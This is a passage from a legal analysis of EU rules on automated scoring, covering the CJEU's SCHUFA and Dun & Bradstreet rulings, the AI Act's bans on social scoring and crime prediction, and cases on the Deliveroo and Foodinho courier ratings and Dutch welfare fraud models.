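On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that the score was itself the decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the CJEU treated it as automated processing. It also found that the score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had established that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". An agency's scoring therefore falls under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU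 thought a narrower reading would let people circumvent the article.

Having a loan officer at the bank therefore does not take the agency outside Article 22 if the officer nearly always follows the score. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects, so the agency needs one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law supplied one, since the relevant provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left that court to decide.

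The judgment's reach is less certain. A comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, described it as less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and pointed out that the CJEU had relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU gave no percentage for how often a lender must follow scores to draw strongly on them. If a bank lends to four in ten applicants with poor scores, a court might find that it does not draw strongly on them.

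The CJEU's argument about the gap also concerned three parties. A bank that scores its own applicants, or a platform that scores its own drivers before a manager dismisses them, knows how the score works and could explain it. A court might still treat the score as the decision if the manager always follows it, but it would have to extend the CJEU's reasoning to do so. Otherwise, the court would again have to decide whether the manager's review was real.

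### The right to an explanation

The threshold also determines what people can find out. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy and told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". A federal court found this insufficient in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough.

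CK challenged that refusal in a Vienna court. The court noticed that the information the agency had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The court's expert recommended that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also recommended a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency disclosed.

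The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced their result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough. The agency might do better to tell her how far a different address or age would have changed the outcome. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against her right. Austria could not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret was at stake.

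CK had a right to an explanation because the assessment counted as an automated decision. If the phone company's staff had treated the score as one consideration among several, the agency could have argued that it made no such decision and did not have to explain its method. When a score is only part of the reason for a decision against an applicant, she can still ask for her data, but she may not learn how the agency used it.

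### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in the data half of its "digital omnibus" package, but the EU has not changed it. The proposal would have turned the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also have specified that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then have automated refusals more confidently, without hiring reviewers or asking for consent.

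Governments have resisted the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22. The first compromise text in the Council apparently dropped them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February, after which the two can begin negotiations. Only the other half of the package, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, has become law.

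### A "sufficiently important role" in social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) does not contain the word "solely". The European Commission gives the example of an authority that combines an AI system's rating of people's trustworthiness with a human assessment of additional facts. The ban can still apply if the AI-generated score "plays a sufficiently important role in the final decision".

The AI's part in producing the score must be sufficiently important too. Suppose a housing office gives applicants up to 100 points. Clerks award up to 95 from a fixed table, and an AI system awards up to five for "reliability". The office may follow the total in every case, but the AI contributes little to it. But if five points usually separate the families who get a flat from those who do not, the AI system decides who gets a flat in many cases. A court would learn more from counting the families whose result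 the AI points changed than from the AI's share of the points.

Another reason human review protects a scorer less under the ban than under Article 22 is that an extra inspection is itself unfavourable treatment. A welfare office that uses a fraud score to choose whom to investigate has treated those people worse before any official looks at their files, and an official who clears them afterwards cannot undo that. Under Article 22, the office could argue that an inspection alone does not affect anyone significantly enough for the article to apply. The system's provider cannot easily rely on its customers' reviewers either, because the ban covers selling a system capable of producing the forbidden treatment.

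### Predicting crimes solely from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The reason, according to the Act's preamble, is that people should answer for their actions rather than predictions based on a profile. The Commission's clearest example is a police force that uses AI to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

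Here, adding a human reviewer should not by itself change the result. If a detective sees only the person's age and address and agrees with the prediction, she has added no information, so the prediction still rests solely on a profile. Under Article 22, however, her review might take the decision outside the rule if she had the authority to disagree and seriously considered doing so.

The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The Commission gives the example of police who suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because of verifiable conversations about buying weapons on the dark web. The police may use an AI system that combines the suspects' number plate records with predictions about where crimes occur. Because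 the assessment must "already" be based on such facts, police cannot rank a whole town by profile and then look for facts about whoever comes top.

Suppose police are banned from using a system that scores residents from 0 to 100 on their risk of committing burglary, based on their age, address, debts and car. Then a witness photographs one resident's van outside a burgled shop, and the detective on the case runs the resident's name through the system. It gives him 78 points for his profile and two for the van. The photograph is verifiable and linked to a crime, so the detective can say that the system only supports an assessment she has begun, even though the 78 points come from the same data as before.

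The Commission tries to limit this by insisting that the AI support the human's assessment, not make it, and that any other added element a scorer relies on be "real, substantial and meaningful". An inspector could therefore object that the detective ignored the photograph and followed the score. But the article sets no minimum weight for the fact, and the Commission presents the exception as providing legal certainty. Its list of permitted systems includes one that helps a judge decide on pre-trial detention, trained on criminal histories, age group, income and employment status.

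The Commission takes some further guidance on the human's role from *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 CJEU judgment on airline passenger records. The judgment required a person to review each automated match against objective criteria before anyone acted on it. A system that benefits from the exception and is used by the police also becomes high-risk, so its overseers must have the competence and authority to intervene and must guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

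### How often reviewers overrule a score

All these thresholds depend on how reviewers behave, and the evidence on that varies widely. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019, reported that they questioned fewer than one in 100. He thought this was because they lacked time, feared their superiors and believed the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the scheme after its constitutional court ruled against it. The Commission cites the scheme as similar to its own example of a forbidden score for jobseekers.

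Staff at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide which reports to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the score alone would have produced. Staff disagreed with the score in about a third of cases, and the gap between the rates at which they investigated Black and white children was 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. The comparison is partly hypothetical, since the county never meant the score to decide alone. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) had a better test, because a technical fault had made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

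Experimental results also conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not defer more to the algorithm, though they could still have deferred too much to both. In an experiment published in 2025 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did little to correct the discrimination.

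The Polish and Pennsylvanian figures suggest that reviewers can correct a score if their job gives them time, information of their own and permission to disagree. They do not show how much a score influenced the decisions in which the reviewer agreed with it. Suppose an official would refuse 20 of 100 applicants without any score, and a system also recommends refusing 20, of whom 18 are the same people. The official would agree with the system in 96 cases without ever looking at it, while a colleague who always followed it would agree in all 100. An inspector who saw only the agreement rates could easily conclude that both were simply following the system.

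Randomly withholding the score in some cases can show whether it influences decisions. Imai and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a pre-trial risk assessment for some defendants and not for others. In about 1,900 cases, seeing the assessment made little difference overall to the judge's decisions, so the judge's agreement with it would have been poor evidence of its influence.

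### What a stricter threshold costs

The Commission's "sufficiently important role" threshold for social scoring is the hardest to evade, because adding a token reviewer or a fact that nobody considers does not reduce a score's influence on a decision. The word "solely" is much easier to evade, either by giving a reviewer some real discretion under Article 22 or by adding one relevant fact under Article 5(1)(d). The SCHUFA test is between the two in difficulty. A bank could tell its staff to overrule one poor score in ten, chosen more or less at random, and then argue that a poor score no longer leads to refusal in almost all cases. This would help little against the social scoring ban, because the score would still determine the other nine decisions.

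A social worker who consults a score only when two applicants seem equally deserving cannot tell from the Guidelines whether its role is sufficiently important for the ban to apply, and her employer may be fined if she guesses wrong. The cautious response is to drop the score, which protects applicants if the score is bad but harms them if it is good. Enforcement is also harder, because a market surveillance authority would need records of the score's recommendation, the official's decision and preferably the decision she would have made without the score. Few offices keep such records.

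The low threshold in Article 5(1)(c) is workable because the ban applies only if the score also fails the context test or the proportionality test. A bank can therefore base a lending decision entirely on a sound credit score without breaching the ban. Article 22 has no such fairness test, so the same threshold there would require the bank to find an exception for almost every score its staff took seriously, however good their own judgement. This is a reason to keep "solely" in Article 22 and police sham reviews instead of lowering the threshold.

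The case for keeping the word "solely" in Article 5(1)(d) is weaker, since that ban concerns the police and the courts, and a prediction based mostly on a profile can escape it by including one fact. But a lower threshold might also forbid the tool that the Commission accepts for early release from prison, which combines a profile with facts about past offences and behaviour. Parole officers would have to establish how much the profile mattered before they could use the tool.

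## Disproportionate treatment: ratings of gig workers

A courier who loses shifts because she often logs in late cannot use the context test, since the data and the treatment both belong to the same job. She would have to rely on the proportionality test, which can forbid a score even if it is used only in its original setting.

### How the Commission weighs treatment against conduct

The European Commission would compare how severely the treatment affects a person, including any interference with their fundamental rights, with how serious their behaviour was. Treatment is disproportionate if it is excessive for the scorer's aim, which must be legitimate. The Commission also refers to the general principle of proportionality, which in EU law usually requires a measure to go no further than necessary to achieve its aim. An inspector could therefore ask whether a platform had a milder way to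 get its couriers to turn up.

The Commission also lists fairness and "general ethical considerations" as factors to weigh, but these will resolve few disputes between a platform and its couriers. Its reference to laws that set criteria and procedures for the treatment in question is more helpful. For shifts and dismissals, the relevant law is labour law, much of which is national, so the same score could pass the test in one member state and fail it in another.

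Employers may still score their staff, since the Commission does not regard "specific employee evaluations" as banned in themselves. But it also lists reliability and performance at work among the personal characteristics on which a banned score may rest, so a score that measures work can still be banned. The ban protects anyone who is scored, whatever their contract, so it makes little difference that many couriers and drivers are not formally employees.

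### How Deliveroo ranked its couriers

Until November 2020, the food delivery platform Deliveroo ranked its Italian couriers on two indices to decide when they could book work. The Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), a labour judge's order of 31 December 2020, describes the system in detail.

The reliability index fell when a courier failed to log in within 15 minutes of the start of a session he had booked and not cancelled. The participation index depended on how often he made himself available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, when most people order. Deliveroo calculated both over his last 14 days of work. Each Monday, the 15% of couriers with the best figures could book the following week's sessions from 11:00. The next 25% had to wait until 15:00, and everyone else until 17:00 to choose from the sessions that remained.

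One courier testified that he could book up to 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. He said his reliability had once dropped from 86% to 81% because he cancelled weekend sessions with less than 24 hours' notice, which moved him from the second group to the third. If he earned €10 an hour, the drop would have cost him between €110 and €160 a week. Deliveroo denied that late cancellations counted against couriers, but the judge found indications on its website and in its own witness's evidence that they could.

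A courier who logged in 16 minutes late could still make deliveries, but Deliveroo recorded the session as one he had not worked.

### The Bologna ruling

Three trade unions sued Deliveroo in December 2019, arguing that its ranking of couriers penalised those who went on strike. Deliveroo replied that a striker could log in and then refuse every order. The judge rejected this because the app accepted a log-in only from inside the delivery zone, so the striker would have had to report for work. Cancelling the session in advance would have left the strike without effect, since Deliveroo could then have found a replacement.

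The judge applied the law on indirect discrimination, which covers neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally. Italian equality law protects people's beliefs, and Italy's highest court had already held that these include support for a union. A 2019 law extended the same protection to self-employed couriers who work through platforms. The unions only had to present facts that made discrimination likely. Deliveroo then had to show that the ranking served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but it did not, and it never explained how it calculated the indices.

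Deliveroo's main defence was that its system had no data on why a courier was absent and was not meant to have any. But its witness admitted that staff corrected a courier's figures in two situations, after an accident that affected consecutive shifts and when the app had crashed. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons into account when it wanted to, and had chosen not to for strikes, illness or the care of a sick child.

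The judge ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the decision on its website and in a national newspaper. She did not order it to stop using the ranking, because the company had dropped it two months earlier.

*Frank, el algoritmo consciente de Deliveroo* (Fernandez Sanchez, 2021) describes the Bologna court's order as the first time a European court had questioned an algorithm for managing workers and declared that it could discriminate against those who were sick or on strike. That article and IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) both call the algorithm Frank. Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders and played no part in ranking workers.

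The judge objected only to the lack of any way to excuse an absence, not to giving priority to couriers who turn up, so a courier who had simply overslept had no case. The proportionality test could reach further, because it also protects people without an excuse. Getting enough couriers on the road on a Saturday night is a legitimate aim. But it is hard to see why a platform would need to treat a courier who arrived 16 minutes late and worked the rest of the session as if he had never come, particularly if he might then lose most of his next week's work.

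A platform could not defend such a ranking by calling early booking a reward for its best couriers, as Deliveroo did on its website, because a reward can still count as unfavourable treatment of those who miss it. At Deliveroo, 85% of couriers missed it.

### Foodinho's excellence score

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery platform in Italy. It combined more information than Deliveroo into what it called an excellence score, and it told inspectors exactly how. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian data protection authority's second decision against the company, gives the four factors and the weights that Foodinho used in Florence:

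| Factor, over the last 28 days of use | Weight in Florence |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer feedback | 33% |
| Time worked in high-demand slots, usually weekend dinners | 17% |
| Booked slots for which the courier did not check in | 5% |

Foodinho rescaled each factor so that the lowest-scoring courier in the city got 0 and the highest-scoring got 5. It then combined the factors, gave more weight to recent days, and rescaled the total the same way. Twice a week, couriers with higher totals could book slots before the others.

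Suppose a courier scores 3 for orders, 4 for feedback, 2 for high-demand slots and a perfect 5 for attendance. Ignoring the extra weight for recent days, her total is 3.26. If she stops working weekends to look after her children, and her score for high-demand slots falls to 0, her total falls to 2.92. If the totals in her city range from 2.5 to 4.5, rescaling turns 3.26 into 1.9 and 2.92 into about 1.05, so she loses almost half her rescaled score.

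A courier's score can fall without any change in what she does, because another courier's good month raises the top of the scale. This is awkward under the proportionality test, which compares a person's treatment with their behaviour. The platform has a limited number of slots, which is a good reason to rank couriers, but it does not show that the lowest-ranked should be left with almost nothing.

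Foodinho argued that its couriers were free to book any slot they liked. The Garante rejected this because the company's own figures showed that in Rome and Milan some slots filled up every day. Couriers with low scores could not book those slots.

### What the Italian authority decided

In June 2021 the Garante issued its first fine against Foodinho, for €2.6 million. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* summarises the decision. According to Hodge, in *Italian DPA cites biased tech in $3.1M GDPR fine*, the company's rating system could favour or penalise couriers depending on how many jobs they accepted, completed on time or rejected. The Garante found that both the score and the system that assigned orders made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Foodinho could justify these decisions as necessary for its contracts with the couriers,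 but it had not given the couriers the safeguards that the article requires, such as a way to contest a decision.

Hunton's *Italian Garante Fines Deliveroo 2.5M Euros for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* reports that the Garante then fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in August 2021 over its handling of the data of about 8,000 couriers. The Garante found that the company had not been open about the algorithm that managed shifts, and that the app's data collection was disproportionate. The second finding concerned how much the company knew about its couriers, not how harshly it treated them. A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies* adds that Deliveroo had to start checking regularly whether its algorithms produced correct results.

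The Garante investigated Foodinho again after press reports about Sebastian Galassi, a courier who died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. An employee had disabled his account to stop anyone else from using it, and the system then automatically sent him the usual deactivation message. The new investigation covered the whole platform.

The Garante found that Foodinho had made no significant changes since 2021. Couriers could complain about customer feedback, but they could not see which customer or order a bad mark came from, so they had little to base a complaint on. The company's expert cited 198 manual changes to scores and slots across Italy in seven days as evidence of human involvement. The Garante thought this far too few for a platform with thousands of couriers, and noted that staff had made these changes after the system assigned the scores.

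Inspectors also found that the system gave every Italian courier a second rating, fixed at 4.5, which the company did not use and had not known about. Until August 2023, the app tracked couriers' positions while they were disconnected, even when it was closed, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

The 2024 decision relied on labour law as well as the GDPR. Since 2019 Italian law has forbidden platforms to exclude couriers, or give them less work, because they refuse jobs. According to Foodinho's staff training slides, the company cancelled a courier's guaranteed place in a slot if he handed back every order in it. Its records listed handed-back orders as a reason for disconnecting couriers, although it had assured the Garante that it did not do this in Italy. The Garante also found that the score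 itself broke the law, because its factors reduced the work offered to couriers who did not accept jobs.

That last finding is broad, because almost any ranking that rewards people for doing more work gives less to those who do less. A strict reading would leave platforms few ways to allocate work besides a lottery or a queue. A narrower reading would let them count factors such as punctuality, but not the number of orders, which had the largest weight in Florence.

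The Garante fined Foodinho €5 million. It also ordered the company to give couriers a way to have automated decisions reviewed, and to ensure that customer feedback could not lead to discrimination. In November 2023 a court in Palermo had reached a similar result by the same reasoning as the Bologna court. Of the score's four factors, it held that the number of orders, work in high-demand slots and missed check-ins were discriminatory, but customer feedback was not.

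### Closing an account

Losing an account is worse than losing priority, so only more serious conduct can justify it. In 2022, when 36,545 couriers were active on its platform, Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked accounts 53,861 times. The system blocked accounts automatically, for example when a courier was holding too much of the customers' cash or had an expired document. Staff reactivated the account manually once the courier had dealt with the problem, and a short block of this kind is easy to defend.

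When deactivating a courier, Foodinho usually suspended the account and gave the courier six days to reply by email. One ground was using bots, which it recognised when someone booked slots on different days in less than a second. If the evidence is good, closing the account is reasonable, since the bot takes shifts from other couriers. But the Garante also found that operators had disconnected couriers for a "bad rating". Customers may give a low mark because the restaurant was slow, and a courier who cannot see which order the mark was for cannot point this out. A plain average of customers' marks is outside the ban, but a platform that uses AI to combine the marks with other data would have to justify closing an account.

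The best-known cases on closed accounts concern drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by British and Portuguese drivers against Uber and Ola, two ride-hailing companies that manage their European drivers' data from the Netherlands. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said a specialist team had examined each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found the staff's role to be little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

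The closures therefore counted as automated decisions under the GDPR, and Uber had to explain them despite its claim to trade secrets. The court also ordered Uber and Ola to explain other systems, including Uber's method of setting fares and the scores Ola used to estimate the probability that a driver was committing fraud. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not given two drivers enough information, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

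The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud, or whether closing their accounts was too harsh. Nobody could have judged at that point whether the closures were proportionate to the conduct, because the drivers did not know exactly what they were accused of. Under the AI Act's ban, the company would have to show an inspector that the closures were proportionate.

### The Platform Work Directive

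The EU has since passed a law on platform work, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, or the Platform Work Directive. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 11 November 2024, two days before the second Foodinho decision (Eurofound, *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, 2024). Its rules on algorithms apply whether a platform calls its workers employees or contractors. They cover automated systems that take or support decisions about work, pay or accounts, so a platform cannot avoid them by having a manager approve the result or by using simple arithmetic instead of AI.

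The directive forbids platforms to use such systems to process certain data:

- data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or on private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives
- data collected while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- any data used to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or going on strike
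- any data used to infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, health or union membership
- biometric data used to identify someone by searching a database of other people

Other provisions require that a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, or to do something equally harmful to the worker. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision by the day it takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation of other significant decisions that an automated system made or supported. They can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

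Platforms must also work with workers' representatives to assess, at least every two years, how their systems' decisions affect workers. A platform that finds a high risk of discrimination must change the system or stop using it. Data protection authorities enforce most of these rules and can impose fines on the same scale as under the GDPR.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Some usually miss such deadlines, and the Commission typically sends them formal notices within a few months. A delay matters to workers because a directive binds states, and a courier cannot normally rely on one directly against a private company. In a state that has missed the deadline, she can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for her loss.

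Some countries already had some of these rules. Italy banned platforms from penalising workers for refusing jobs. Spain passed a law in 2021 that presumes delivery couriers to be employees and entitles workers' representatives to know how algorithms affect working conditions.

### A courier who strikes on Saturday and has flu on Sunday

Suppose a courier books dinner slots for Saturday and Sunday. He joins a strike on Saturday and is in bed with flu on Sunday, and he misses both slots without cancelling them. His score falls, and the following week he can book two hours instead of 15.

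When a gig worker's rating falls because he went on strike or had the flu, labour law gives him the most direct protection, at least in Italy. The Bologna ruling covers the strike almost exactly, and he would not need to prove that the platform meant to punish him. A claim based on the flu is harder, because the judge extended her reasoning to illness but relied on union activity as the protected ground. EU equality law protects disabled people, but the Court of Justice has held that illness alone is not a disability. Elsewhere in the EU he might need a national rule on sick leave, and such rules often do not cover the self-employed.

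The directive's list of forbidden data does not help a courier whose rating falls after he misses sessions through illness or a strike. A platform that only counts missed sessions has not predicted the strike or inferred the illness. The list might encourage platforms to ignore the reasons for absences, which the Bologna judge condemned, since a platform could claim that it is not allowed to find out why a courier stayed at home. That would be a poor excuse, because a platform does not need to infer an illness when the courier has sent in a doctor's note.

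The directive's procedures are more useful to him. He can ask why his score fell, explain where he was and request a review. He could also argue that a human should have made the decision, because losing 13 of his 15 hours is as harmful as a restriction on his account. But the platform has to restore his score only if it infringed a right, and for the strike that right comes from national labour law.

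The AI Act's ban would not apply if the platform only counted missed sessions and sorted couriers by the total, because simple arithmetic is not AI. Foodinho's fixed weights would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason. If the platform instead trained a model on past bookings to predict which couriers will miss sessions, and ranked them by the result, it would be using AI to evaluate people on their behaviour over time, and the lower-ranked couriers would get less work.

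The strike should be an easy case under the proportionality test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to strike, so the courier did nothing that deserves worse treatment, and the Commission counts interference with fundamental rights as part of the harm. The platform could object that he might at least have cancelled his Sunday shift. But losing a week's income is a harsh penalty for not cancelling, especially since the platform could let couriers give a reason.

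A platform would have a stronger case against a courier who missed ten sessions without explanation, though its case would still depend partly on how it describes the job. If it says couriers are self-employed and free to turn down work, it cannot easily treat a refused order as misbehaviour. If it treats them as employees, it can expect them to do the work but must also respect their rights to strike and to take sick leave.

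No court or authority appears to have applied the ban to a gig worker's score. All the conduct in the Deliveroo, Foodinho, Uber and Ola cases predates February 2025, when the ban began to apply, and the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under it in any sector when it published its analysis. Unions also have little reason to rely on the ban. In a labour court they can win damages, and once they have shown a likely disadvantage, the platform has to justify it. Under the ban, they can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can fine the platform, but the fine does not go to the courier, and someone must first establish that the score involved AI. The ban would be most useful to a courier with no protected reason for his absence, such as the one who overslept, if a trained model then cut most of his hours.

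## Relevant data: fraud risk scores in welfare and tax

Unlike a courier's rating, which at least reflects what he did at work, a benefit claimant's fraud score can be high even if she did nothing wrong, because she resembles past claimants who were overpaid. The European Commission accepts that public authorities may use such scores, since checking who gets benefits is a legitimate aim, but it objects when the data are not relevant to the score's purpose. Article 5(1)(c) does not mention relevance, so readers have to infer what counts as relevant from the examples in the Guidelines.

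### What the Commission counts as relevant

In one of the Commission's examples, a national tax authority runs an AI tool over every tax return in the country to pick out those that need a closer look. The Commission regards yearly income, property, cars and data on family members as relevant. But the tool also uses taxpayers' social habits and internet connections, which the Commission regards as irrelevant, so the ban applies. The Commission does not say how much weight the irrelevant data must carry, so a tax office can't tell whether one irrelevant variable among 50 would bring its tool under the ban.

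Another example is the fraud score for household allowances that uses the nationality of a claimant's spouse, whether the family has an internet connection, and people's behavior on social platforms and performance at work. The Commission contrasts these inputs with lawfully collected data relevant to allocating the benefit, which an agency may use to estimate fraud risk. For a housing allowance, such data would include the rent, the household's income and the number of people living there.

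The Commission's test is looser for private companies, whose fraud checks may draw on any source that is "objectively relevant" to the risk. No statute lists the facts that entitle someone to buy from a shop, so the Commission has nothing more definite to refer to.

The Commission's examples are not entirely consistent. Data on family members are relevant to a tax return, but family status does not seem relevant to fraud in student housing grants. The example of a banned system that uses low income and dual nationality to detect child benefit fraud is more puzzling. Income often determines how much support a family receives, so the agency should be able to use income data under the Commission's rule.

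The best explanation is that a fact can be relevant to what someone is owed without being evidence that she is cheating. An agency needs a mother's income to calculate her allowance, and it can reasonably compare the figure she declared with her employer's records. But a low figure is a weaker reason to suspect her. The Commission may also have included low income because the families in that example lose their benefits and fall into debt.

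An extra inspection already counts as unfavourable treatment, so an agency cannot avoid the ban by arguing that its score is only used to open an investigation. Even if the data are relevant, the inspection must be justified and proportionate, and a request for two payslips is much easier to defend than an unannounced home visit.

### How a fraud score is trained, and how often it is wrong

An agency trains a fraud score much as a lender trains a credit score, but on claimants it has already investigated, each labelled by whether the investigator found an overpayment or fraud. It then ranks current claimants by score and investigates as many of the highest-scoring ones as it has staff for.

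Suppose an agency scores 100,000 claimants with a system that flags 80% of those who are cheating and 5% of those who are not. The share of flagged people who are honest depends heavily on how common cheating is.

| | 1% are cheating | 10% are cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged | 800 | 8,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| Share of flagged claimants who are honest | 86% | 36% |

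The system makes the same kind of errors in both columns, but when cheating is rare, honest claimants are so numerous that the 5% wrongly flagged far outnumber the cheats. The agency would still consider the system a success, because inspecting the 5,750 people it flags finds 800 cheats, while 5,750 random inspections would find only about 58. The agency's enthusiasm and the claimants' anger are both reasonable.

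The harm from these false alarms depends on what the agency does next. If an official reviews each file and closes it, the 4,950 people wrongly flagged each lose an hour or two. If the agency suspends payments until it has finished checking, they may be unable to pay the rent.

The training data can add an error that these figures don't measure. Suppose overpayments are equally common among lone parents and couples, at 5%. Investigators question lone parents more closely and find 80% of their overpayments, but only 40% of couples'. The records will show overpayments in 4% of lone-parent cases and 2% of couples' cases, and a model trained on them will rate lone parents as twice as risky. Adding more data collected the same way would not correct the error.

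### SyRI and the secret model

Outsiders cannot judge whether an agency's data are relevant if the agency keeps them secret, as the Netherlands did with SyRI (System Risk Indication), which looked for benefit, tax and labour fraud. Dutch rules of 2014 let municipalities, the tax authority and other bodies combine up to 17 categories of records, including work, taxes, property, education, debts and benefits. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, said it could hardly think of any personal data that the list left out.

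For each project, an agency replaced names with codes and ran the combined files through a risk model. Ministry analysts then examined the matches and decided which people or addresses to report as worth investigating. Authorities used the system in poorer districts of cities such as Rotterdam and Haarlem. The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators because it thought people would adapt their behaviour.

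Civil rights groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud. But neither the court nor the people flagged could check how the model worked, and the state did not routinely tell people they had been flagged. The court also saw a risk that a system used only in problem districts would discriminate against people who were poor or had a migrant background. The state did not appeal.

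The court did not rule that any particular category of data was irrelevant, and the law it applied did not require it to. An inspector enforcing the AI Act would start closer to the claimants' position, because the Commission leaves it to the authority to justify its data. A state could hardly do that without naming its indicators.

### Nationality and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for the benefit by their risk of errors and fraud (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but was not told why the system had chosen them. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

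Nationality had some bearing on eligibility, because foreign parents needed the right kind of residence status. But the agency could check that status without treating every foreign passport as a sign of risk. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in this model.

The consequences were severe because of how the agency treated mistakes. A family that could not prove it had paid its small share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. For example, a family that had received €15,000 and failed to pay €300 of its share could owe the full €15,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from the usual repayment plans. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over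 the scandal in January 2021.

The score caused only part of this. It decided which of many families came under scrutiny, but the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits came from the agency's strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court had upheld until 2019. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency, with no need for a score. The Commission's example of the child benefit system with low income and dual nationality closely follows this case and appears under both the context test and the proportionality test. Removing nationality from the model would have answered only the first objection. (The tax authority's separate blacklist, FSV, was also unlawful, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.)

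### Rotterdam's 315 variables

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data and published its analysis with *WIRED* in 2023. The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. The model's 315 variables included age, gender, knowledge of Dutch, relationships and caseworkers' notes about a person's appearance.

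Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise someone's score. The model combined its variables in hundreds of small decision trees, so the effect of each variable depended on the others. As a result, no caseworker could have explained to a claimant why she ranked above her neighbour. The city stopped using the model in 2021, the year its audit office warned of biased results.

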